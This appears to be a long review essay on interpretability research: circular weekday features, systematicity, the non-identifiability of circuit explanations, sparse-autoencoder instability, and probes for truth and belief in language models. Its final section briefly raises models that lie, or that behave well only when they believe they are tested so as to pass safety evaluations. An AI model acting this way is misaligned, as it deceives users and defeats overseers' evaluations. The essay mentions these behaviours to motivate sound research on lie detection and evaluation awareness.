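Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be split because they vary independently, and a set of dog breeds with one direction each could be split because the breeds are never active together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a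 different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single direction represents "one day later".

Mistral and Llama 3 use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the activation to another day's place on the circle. At least in early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 has the circles too but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, compared with 31 for Mistral, so its circles are poor evidence that it can reason about days.

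A circle also suggests that the points between two days mean something, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Tuesday. But in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found that clock times moved a Llama model's activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, but pushing it in a different direction, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one or two hours. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, and fitting a smooth curve through them adds intermediate values that the model doesn't appear to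 use.

The linear representation hypothesis could mean that networks represent every feature as a single direction, or only that they represent some features this way. Weekdays are a counterexample to the first version. Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute the second, because its defenders can always say that weekdays are an exception. They recommend specifying the model, layer, feature and data, and stating whether the claim is that the feature can be decoded or that the network uses it.

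The choice of feature can determine the result of a probing test. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The low accuracy of the color probes was evidence against the researchers' description of the board, although it had looked like evidence against linear representation.

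### Who chased whom

If a network represents a sentence by adding up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same representation, which doesn't show who chases whom. Lovering and Pavlick left out this kind of structure. It matters to Fodor's theory because of an argument he made with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a connection between abilities that they called systematicity. They argued that people have it because both thoughts are built from the same parts.

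Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that researchers who take up this challenge usually test only behaviour. Such tests can mislead, as they have in research on animals. Some animals that are shown two red shapes correctly choose a pair of blue shapes over a red one and a blue one, as if they understood sameness. Further experiments showed that certain animals were responding only to how varied a set was.

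Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of words in grammatical positions where those words appeared in training. It is strongly systematic if it can handle a word in a position where that word never appeared in training, including inside embedded clauses. In one version of SCAN, a well-known set of artificial commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", networks train on as little as 1% of the commands. Even at 2%, each test command without an "and" appears in the training data eight times on average, so Vegner and colleagues suspect that success on this version shows only weak systematicity.

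Even a well-designed test may not settle whether a network's representations are systematic. If the network passes, someone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument will conclude that they are, but someone who rejects it needs to examine the representations directly. If the network fails, its representations may still be systematic, but a later component might be unable to use them. Vegner and colleagues compare this to a child who understands that hidden objects still exist but is too distracted to look for them.

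McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the representations directly. They started from a method for combining symbols in vectors that Paul Smolensky, a co-author, proposed in 1990. Each item (filler) and each position (role) has a vector. A filler is bound to its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and the results for all the pairs are then added. In a simple case, the fillers A and C are the numbers 1 and 3, and the roles of first and second place are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). CA then becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), whereas adding the letters without roles gives 4 both times.

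McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. In ten small networks that reversed lists of letters, the answers were right at least 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. Accuracy was poor when every letter had the same role. A formula with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, also did worse than the successful one with 21, so the success was not just due to having more numbers to adjust.

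They then applied the method to seven large language models. In one of them, GPT-OSS, they replaced the activations for nearly the whole input while the model did arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks, and its behaviour stayed largely the same. They also edited a sentence inside a model by moving "clever" from the subject to the object in the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". These results show much more than decodability, because the model used the structure that the formula described.

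Their formula also predicted activations for sentences with "scientist" as the subject after being fitted only to sentences in which the word had other roles. This shows that the models combine words and roles in a regular way, but it is not strong systematicity in Hadley's sense, because the models had surely been trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

It is less clear that the structure is the kind Fodor had in mind. At the full stop after a complicated sentence, roles based on a word's position from both ends fitted much better than grammatical roles. That looks more like an ordered list than a thought with nested parts. A good fit also doesn't show that a model has every distinction in the formula, since a formula with richer roles can also fit a model with simpler ones.

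*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives a similar test for image models from what they need to handle new combinations of familiar properties. The test measures how closely a model's activations match a sum of separate parts, one for each property. A model can classify every property perfectly and still fail, so the test measures something an ordinary probe doesn't.

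### Choosing the theory

A researcher who doesn't want to choose between Fodor and Park might start from what any theory of concepts should explain. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) lists thirteen operations that recur in research on animals, people and AI. For example, someone with the concept of a zebra can recognise a new zebra, tell it from a horse, combine "horse" and "stripes", infer that a zebra eats plants, and revise the concept on learning that the okapi, despite its stripes, is not a zebra. Shani compares ten kinds of mathematics and finds that none naturally supports all thirteen operations. Vectors are good for similarity and categories, but need additions to support inference or a connection to the world.

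The list helps show how much a set of tests leaves out. Lovering and Pavlick cover recognition and a simple kind of combination, but not revision or inference. Shani doesn't claim that the list is complete, and it doesn't establish how many of the operations a network needs to have a concept. A toddler may point at every zebra in the zoo without knowing what zebras eat. Some people would say that she has the concept, and others that she has part of it. People would disagree in the same way about a network that passed nine of thirteen tests.

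A test derived from a theory such as Fodor's or Park's can settle whether a model has a concept, but only for people who accept the theory. If a concept is a factor that can vary by itself in the output, as Park and colleagues propose, then LLaMA-2's gender direction is very good evidence that the model represents gender. Fodor could reply that turning "king" into "queen" shows skill with words, not an ability to think about women as such. A teleosemanticist would want to know what function the direction served during training. Repeating the experiment with many more concepts wouldn't change either one's mind, because neither disputes the results.

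Evidence can still be a reason to revise a theory. When Engels and colleagues found that weekdays had no single direction in Mistral, they widened the definition of a feature to include circles rather than conclude that Mistral doesn't represent weekdays. They trusted the evidence of representation over the definition. This was reasonable, because Mistral could often work out which day comes two days after Monday, and moving its activation around the circle changed the answer.

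## When several answers pass the same test

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Hui and Walter's equations for two tuberculosis tests had two solutions, so the error rates were identifiable only by also assuming that the standard test was of some practical use.

Explanations of neural networks raise the same problem. Two researchers who accept the same theory of concepts and use the same test might still find different answers that both pass it perfectly.

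### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list most of the possible explanations of what each one does. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is 1.

A network could build XOR of two inputs, *A* and *B*, from simpler logic gates in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether the inputs are not both 1 (NAND), and output 1 if both checks succeed. Or it could check whether only *A* is 1 and whether only *B* is 1, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

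| *A* | *B* | OR | NAND | *A* without *B* | *B* without *A* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These algorithms always give the same output but use different concepts to compute it. To find out which one a network uses, researchers can first look for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that gives the right outputs without the rest of the network. They then work out which gate each unit in the circuit could be computing.

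Researchers can instead start with an algorithm and look for units that carry its intermediate values. They check a proposed match with interchange interventions, which copy the activations of those units from a run on one input into a run on another. If some units carry NAND, for example, copying their activations from the input (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) changes NAND from 0 to 1 and leaves OR at 1, so the output should change from 0 to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

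Méloux and colleagues accepted only perfect scores, and still found many answers to each of their four questions.

| Question about the XOR network | Result |
|---|---|
| Is there one circuit? | 85 circuits give every output correctly |
| Does each circuit have one interpretation? | A circuit has 535.8 interpretations on average |
| Does only one algorithm match? | They tested two, and both match |
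| Does an algorithm match in only one place? | The two algorithms match in 159 ways between them |

There are so many interpretations partly because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. A researcher who sets the threshold at 0.25 will call the unit an OR gate, and one who sets it at 0.75 will call it an AND gate.

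Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

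Some of these explanations may not conflict, since a network with spare units can contain two circuits that both work. The rival interpretations are more troubling, because they assign different gates to the same units. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is sufficient reason to reject an explanation. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

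### Four mugs and a shortcut

These experiments limited how a gate's value could correspond to activations. Without any limits, almost any network passes the test for almost any algorithm. The mathematician Max Newman made a similar argument in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure, as Landini explains in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*.

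Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that the members of any collection stand in relations with any structure you like, provided that the collection has the right number of members. For example, if four mugs stand in a row, the relation between each mug and the one to its right has the same structure as "is the mother of" has among four generations of women, each the mother of the next. To learn that some relation on the mugs has this structure is therefore to learn only how many mugs there are. According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, the objection is that everything except the number would follow from logic, but knowledge of the external world has to come from experience.

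Russell could have replied that the relation among the mugs is trivial and that physics is about important ones. Newman anticipated this reply and thought it hard to defend. The reply requires a way to tell important relations from trivial ones, and structure alone doesn't provide one.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle later used similar "triviality arguments" against the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be matched with the program's states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes David Chalmers's response, which was to require that the system's parts affect one another as the program's parts do. The mugs would fail this requirement because moving one does not affect the next. Interventions might therefore seem to solve the problem.

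An example adapted from Geiger and colleagues shows why they don't. A system receives two shapes and two faces, and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compares the results. A different system could find the final answer in a single step, store it in a part called *D*₂ and report it. Another part, *D*₁, records whether the shapes match, but nothing else in the system uses it. No part records whether the faces match. But we can define "the faces match" as "*D*₁ and *D*₂ agree", and this definition is correct in every case.

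| Shapes match (*D*₁) | Faces match | Final answer (*D*₂) | *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

The definition also passes intervention tests. Suppose that both pairs match, so *D*₁ and *D*₂ are both "yes". To change "the faces match" to "no" and leave the shapes alone, we must set *D*₂ to "no". The system then answers "no", as the natural algorithm predicts. But *D*₂ is the final answer, so we have only overwritten it with the answer we wanted.

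### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something similar is possible in nearly every network. They consider mappings that translate a layer's activation into the variables of an algorithm and back again without losing anything. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

1. If different inputs always produce different activations at a layer, each activation identifies its input.
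2. Anyone who knows the input can calculate every variable in the algorithm. A mapping can therefore translate each activation into the values of those variables, along with whatever it needs to translate them back.
3. An interchange intervention creates a new combination of values, and the algorithm specifies what output should follow.
4. If the layer can lead to every possible output, some activation leads to that one. The mapping can translate the new combination into that activation.
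5. The network then does what the algorithm predicts, whichever algorithm the researcher chose.

The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, and that the network solves the task. These are fairly mild conditions for a language model on a task it can do.

The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, and such a mapping would do little harm in practice if nobody could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such mappings from data. In a small network trained on a task like the one with shapes and faces, nonlinear mappings to the natural algorithm were almost perfectly accurate in all three layers. Linear mappings worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which on its own seemed to show where the network does its work. Nonlinear mappings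 even reached over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights. But for an algorithm that simply copies the first input and then computes the answer, their accuracy stayed around 50%, apparently because the mapping was not powerful enough.

They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Nonlinear mappings reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most powerful mapping was almost perfect throughout the largest model's training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly as the model's own did, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

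The random models presumably passed because the mappings did the task themselves, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes learned random tags from ELMo. The mappings had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names not seen in training, so they had not learned a general way to tell who gives and who receives.

Geiger and colleagues accept, in a limited sense, the theorem's conclusion that the network implements the algorithm, because the mapping lets someone control the output by changing the algorithm's variables. But they deny that this explains much. If we explain a child's success with shapes and faces by the natural algorithm, we expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. A mapping built around one set of inputs doesn't support this kind of prediction.

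They also point out that we sometimes have to prefer the less accurate description of a network to leave room for the network to make errors. Suppose a network follows the natural algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. A slightly odder algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, and the disjunction problem would return.

### Features that change with the random seed

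The most popular method for finding features without choosing concepts in advance has a problem with uniqueness too. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*e*₁ + *z*₂*e*₂ + … + *z*<sub>F</sub>*e*<sub>F</sub> + *b*.

Most of the amounts *z* are zero for any given activation. Each direction *e* is a candidate feature, and researchers try to name it by looking at the texts that activate it.

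If a sparse autoencoder's features were the network's own, training the autoencoder again should produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random initialization between training runs. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

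Changing the length of the list also changes the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that about a third of them carried information absent from the smaller ones. Many of the others were combinations of the smaller autoencoders' features, as "poodle" could be a combination of "dog" and "curly hair". So a small list is incomplete, and a large one does not consist of basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest either choosing a size that suits the task or looking for basic units with other methods.

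In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, and removing them only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions.

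The unstable features lay in a region of activation space that recurred across runs and had fewer dimensions than the region the stable features spanned. Gerasimov and colleagues think that different runs often produce different directions within the same region, just as directions in a town can use north and east or north-east and south-east and still reach every address. To check that this could happen, they created artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but each of those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same cause.

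Stability was also a useful check on plausible-looking results. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatic descriptions of what the features responded to could still score highly. But stability cannot show that a feature is the right one. An older type of autoencoder produced almost no unstable features, yet its reconstructions accounted for only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the standard type. Stability has the same limit as Regnault's comparability, which can reveal disagreement among instruments of one type but cannot establish which type to believe.

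### Chance similarity between models

Landau and Keren argued that similar activations in different models would not settle what the models represent, even if none of the similarity were due to chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some of the similarity is due to chance, and that this part grows with model size.

A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of the same inputs in two models. Even for unrelated activations, its expected value is above zero and grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of inputs. In the comparison that Gröger and colleagues repeated, *n* was 1,024 pairs of images and captions, and *d* was up to eight times *n*. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best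 match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that images no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the best match many times. They took the score *τ* that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded and rescaled the real score *s* to

max[(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0].

For example, if the real score is 0.5 and *τ* is 0.4, the corrected score is 0.17. Before the correction, CKA between vision and language models correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and scores no longer rose systematically with size.

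A different measure was almost unaffected, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. It finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many are the same. About 1% would match by chance, whatever the models' width. More capable models therefore seem to be increasingly similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between inputs.

Whether models converge thus depends on what counts as the same arrangement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) order the criteria by how much they require. They note that the original hypothesis claims the most demanding kind of agreement, while its evidence came from shared neighbours, a weak criterion. Shuffling can remove similarity due to chance but cannot determine which kind of similarity matters for representation.

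### Unstated assumptions

Researchers can make these choices without saying so. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten well-known papers stated the assumptions needed to single out the mechanism each one proposed. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without separately stating what else the claim required, and three others did so in part. The remaining two, both critiques of existing methods, treated validation and the assumptions separately.

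Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the practice is. In a further audit of 30 papers, two people found this substitution in 19 or 26, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They read only abstracts and basic details, so it isn't surprising that they found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, and that result is weak evidence about the full papers.

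The recommendation is reasonable even if the counts are rough. Lin and Liu want authors who make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one and say how the conclusions would change if it were false. In a paper on the Juana sentences, one assumption might be that the proposed circuit includes every route by which the model finds the name. If this were stated, readers would know to look for routes outside the circuit.

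### What a restriction assumes

A useful test has to exclude some mappings. One way is to require linear mappings, which would exclude the trick with *D*₁ and *D*₂ because no weighted sum of the two can show whether they agree. The usual justification for this requirement is that later layers can easily read information stored along directions. By that reasoning, information counts as represented only if the rest of the network can easily read it. Harding's limits on plausible probes involve a similar assumption.

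The restriction can also exclude too much. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the size of the activation, so a linear test would miss part of what they stored. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model, though one could still be found.

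Other restrictions rest on different assumptions. A researcher who requires a mapping to work for new names assumes that a single state should do the same job in many cases, much as Davies required a common factor for tacit knowledge. One who refuses to apply any mapping to an untrained network gives weight to history, as a teleosemanticist would. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. None of these assumptions is a complete account of representation, but each favours some accounts over others, and a test without any such assumption is neutral only because nearly everything passes it.

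Researchers can reply that using a restriction doesn't require believing it. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis. If single features change from run to run but their subspace recurs, for instance, the subspace may be the better level of explanation. A researcher could similarly start with linear mappings and allow others if the linear ones kept failing in a network that handled new cases well. Physicists improved thermometers this way, using standards they knew were imperfect.

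This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the assumptions must be settled first. It requires some result that would count against the hypothesis, and the obvious source is behaviour on new inputs, which exposed the mappings that failed on unfamiliar names. But two restrictions could lead to equally good predictions everywhere. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Someone who only wants to control a network could then use either mapping, but they couldn't tell whether the network has made a mistake, because the same state might be an error under one mapping and correct under the other.

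## Two applied cases: belief and awareness of being tested

A model that tells a user something false may be lying or mistaken, depending on what it believes. Several groups have therefore tried to build a lie detector by reading a model's beliefs from its activations. Others want to know whether a model believes it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only under test could pass safety evaluations it should fail. Both projects need examples labelled by what the model believes, but researchers can usually label them only by what is true.

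### Probes for truth

Researchers build a truth probe much as they build a sentiment probe, but from statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They train it on the activation at each statement's last word in a late layer. Information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so any representation of whether the whole statement is true can only be near the end. Researchers interpret the probe's output, a number between 0 and 1, as the model's degree of belief.

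Azaria and Mitchell published probes of this kind in 2023, using 6,084 statements on six subjects. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on Meta's LLaMA 30b and got accuracies of 69% to 88% on the same subjects. They then tested the probes on statements containing "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

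| Statements tested | Training data | Accuracy across three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other subjects, no negation | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other subjects, no negation | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All subjects without negation, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other subjects, no negation | 72–77% |
| Negated statements about companies | Other subjects, no negation | 43–56% |
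| Negated statements about companies | All subjects without negation, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

Even probes trained on statements like "The earth orbits the sun" did little better than chance on the negations of those statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

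Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a later finding by Bürger and colleagues that suggests what the feature may have been. Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth, a general one and one that is sensitive to negation. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

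*τg* + *τps*,

where *g* is the general direction and *s* the other. For affirmative statements this equals *τ*(*g* + *s*), so a linear probe trained on them points along *g* + *s*. For negated statements it equals *τ*(*g* − *s*). If *g* and *s* are at right angles, the probe gives a negated statement the score

*τ*(|*g*|² − |*s*|²).

If *s* is longer than *g*, the score has the wrong sign, and the probe does worse than chance. The product *τp* is 1 when a statement would be true with any "not" removed. In a training set without negation, "is true" and "would be true without its 'not'" apply to exactly the same statements, so a probe can fit the data equally well with either. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were small nonlinear neural networks, so this is only a sketch of what may have gone wrong.

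Adding negated statements to the training data should help with this confusion. Levinstein and Herrmann expected others to remain, because researchers have to train on settled facts, which also tend to be easy to check online and widely accepted. Also, no list of facts would distinguish truth from belief. If a model has absorbed a popular myth from its training text, a probe that identified truth perfectly would label the myth false, and so be wrong about what the model believes.

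Burns and colleagues (2022) had trained a probe without labels. It gives one probability to a statement and another to its denial, and training rewards it for being confident and for making the two add up to 1. Truth fits this pattern, but so does "true in the Sherlock Holmes stories", at least for statements that the stories settle. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed on simple variations.

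Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude that language models lack beliefs. They replied that sceptics who think a model trained only to predict the next word can't believe anything are confusing what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth, at least some of the time, because this helped them reproduce.

Research since 2023 has produced better probes, but doubt remains about what they measure. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several kinds of probe across 16 models. It reports that probes with only two classes transferred poorly to new data and seemed to track proxies for truth, while one probe with more classes transferred well and found directions that affected the models' outputs. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in the more capable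 models, and warns that its probes may be measuring something other than truth.

### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful they think it is to treat it as a belief. They want such a state to play the role of belief inside the model and to help people interpret the model. The second aim concerns our purposes, so some of the conditions may not be part of what belief is.

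Accuracy requires the state to be right on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, since those beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which they found philosophically tenable, but they rejected this mainly because reasonableness is much harder to test. That is a good reason to use accuracy as a test for belief, but not to make it part of what belief is. A model trained on forged encyclopedias would believe many falsehoods. Donald Davidson held that we can't credit anyone with beliefs unless most of them are true, which would make general accuracy part of being a believer. But even on his view, any particular belief can be false, so the accuracy of a given state is only evidence that it is a belief.

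Coherence is more plausibly part of belief. If a model believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was a French author, the same state should register belief in the conjunction of the two claims, in either order. It should also register equal belief in "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" must add up to 1. Davidson and David Lewis both thought that a subject needs some coherence to have beliefs. If someone accepts that seven is larger than two but denies that two is smaller than seven, it is hard to say what they believe. But people are often incoherent, so a single lapse doesn't show that a state isn't a belief, and the probe may have caused the lapse.

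Uniformity requires one way of decoding belief that works for cities, numbers, job applicants and everything else. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic. They concede that a model could track the truth piecemeal and in a sense have beliefs without a single representation of them. What counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that probes for logically more complex statements worked better at later layers. If someone worked out a rule for which layer to consult, states that now look scattered would count as uniform, even though the model had not changed. Uniformity therefore isn't part of belief, but a lie detector needs uniformity in order to work on subjects where nobody has the answers.

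Use is the condition that is most plausibly part of what belief is. A person who believes that umbrellas keep people dry, and wants to stay dry, will tend to take one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this connection between belief, desire and action "plausibly constitutive" of believing and desiring. An experiment that tests for use still provides only evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and then asking the model what to carry in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that activation as a belief.

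In a simpler experiment, Marks and Tegmark edited candidate truth states while a model judged whether statements were true or false, and the judgments changed. A direction that only controlled the choice between the words "True" and "False" would pass this test, but it would have no obvious effect on advice about umbrellas. Belief is also harder to test this way than grammar, where changing a subject from plural to singular should turn "are" into "is". The expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's aims. If a researcher replaces a false belief with a true one, an honest model will become more informative, but a dishonest one may deceive people more effectively.

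### A test of all four

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four conditions to decoder-only language models, which generate text one token at a time. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the models' running totals and on the outputs of individual attention heads.

| Condition | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for true and false statements | Strong sensitivity to truth in large models |
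| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data | Truth directions consistent across domains |
| Use | Steering activations along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in later behaviour |

The results were most encouraging for the attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play roughly the role of a belief. This qualification is sensible, because someone with a more demanding account could accept every result and still deny that language models can have beliefs.

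The evidence is better for some conditions than for others. Probes trained on varied data found consistent directions, which suggests that the models have a truth direction shared by several topics, but a probe trained only on cities might not find it. The steering results show that the directions affect behaviour, but not that they change it as a change of belief would.

Moderate coherence is the hardest result to interpret. The models may have somewhat confused beliefs, as people do, or they may have coherent beliefs that the probes measure badly. Friedman and Duede raise a third possibility, that beliefs are fragmented, so a model believes one thing in one context and something else in another. Researchers would need to check whether the inconsistencies depend on context or disappear with a better probe, since measuring coherence more precisely wouldn't distinguish these explanations.

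Some other mixed results would be easier to interpret. A state that is accurate but unused is just information, like the phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer. If a model used a different direction for each subject, and each direction met the other three conditions, the model would have beliefs, but nobody could build a general lie detector from any one direction. A state that is coherent and in use but often wrong is probably a set of false beliefs. Requiring accuracy would exclude these states, which are needed to tell lies from mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein treat accuracy as a starting point and hope to extend the method to false beliefs later. Combining the four conditions into a total score would hide these differences.

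### Behaviour across contexts

Friedman and Duede think that methods like these are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers also test behaviour in many contexts. Their best example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting a claim means treating it as settled for some purpose. For example, a barrister may accept in court that her client is honest but still refuse to lend him money. Acceptance guides action, covers many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so it could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

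Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to new evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance can vary with the stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary a model's training, instructions, prompts, available tools and conversation history, and to observe what it does. They cite a neuroscience case in which researchers applied electrical signals to the whole body of weakly electric fish. The researchers had to observe the fish catching prey to learn that such broad signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey produce local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

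This is a fair criticism of probes tested only on lists of isolated statements, but it doesn't show that behaviour is better evidence than activations. Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain mushroom is edible, first for a quiz and then to decide whether to eat it for supper. The model may well answer more cautiously the second time, whether it believes or merely accepts that the mushroom is safe. A good probe could help distinguish the two. If its score stayed the same while the answer became more cautious, that would suggest belief, and if the score fell with no new evidence about the mushroom, that would suggest acceptance. Friedman and Duede would keep internal methods, but they think researchers should study behaviour first and use it to decide what to look for inside the model.

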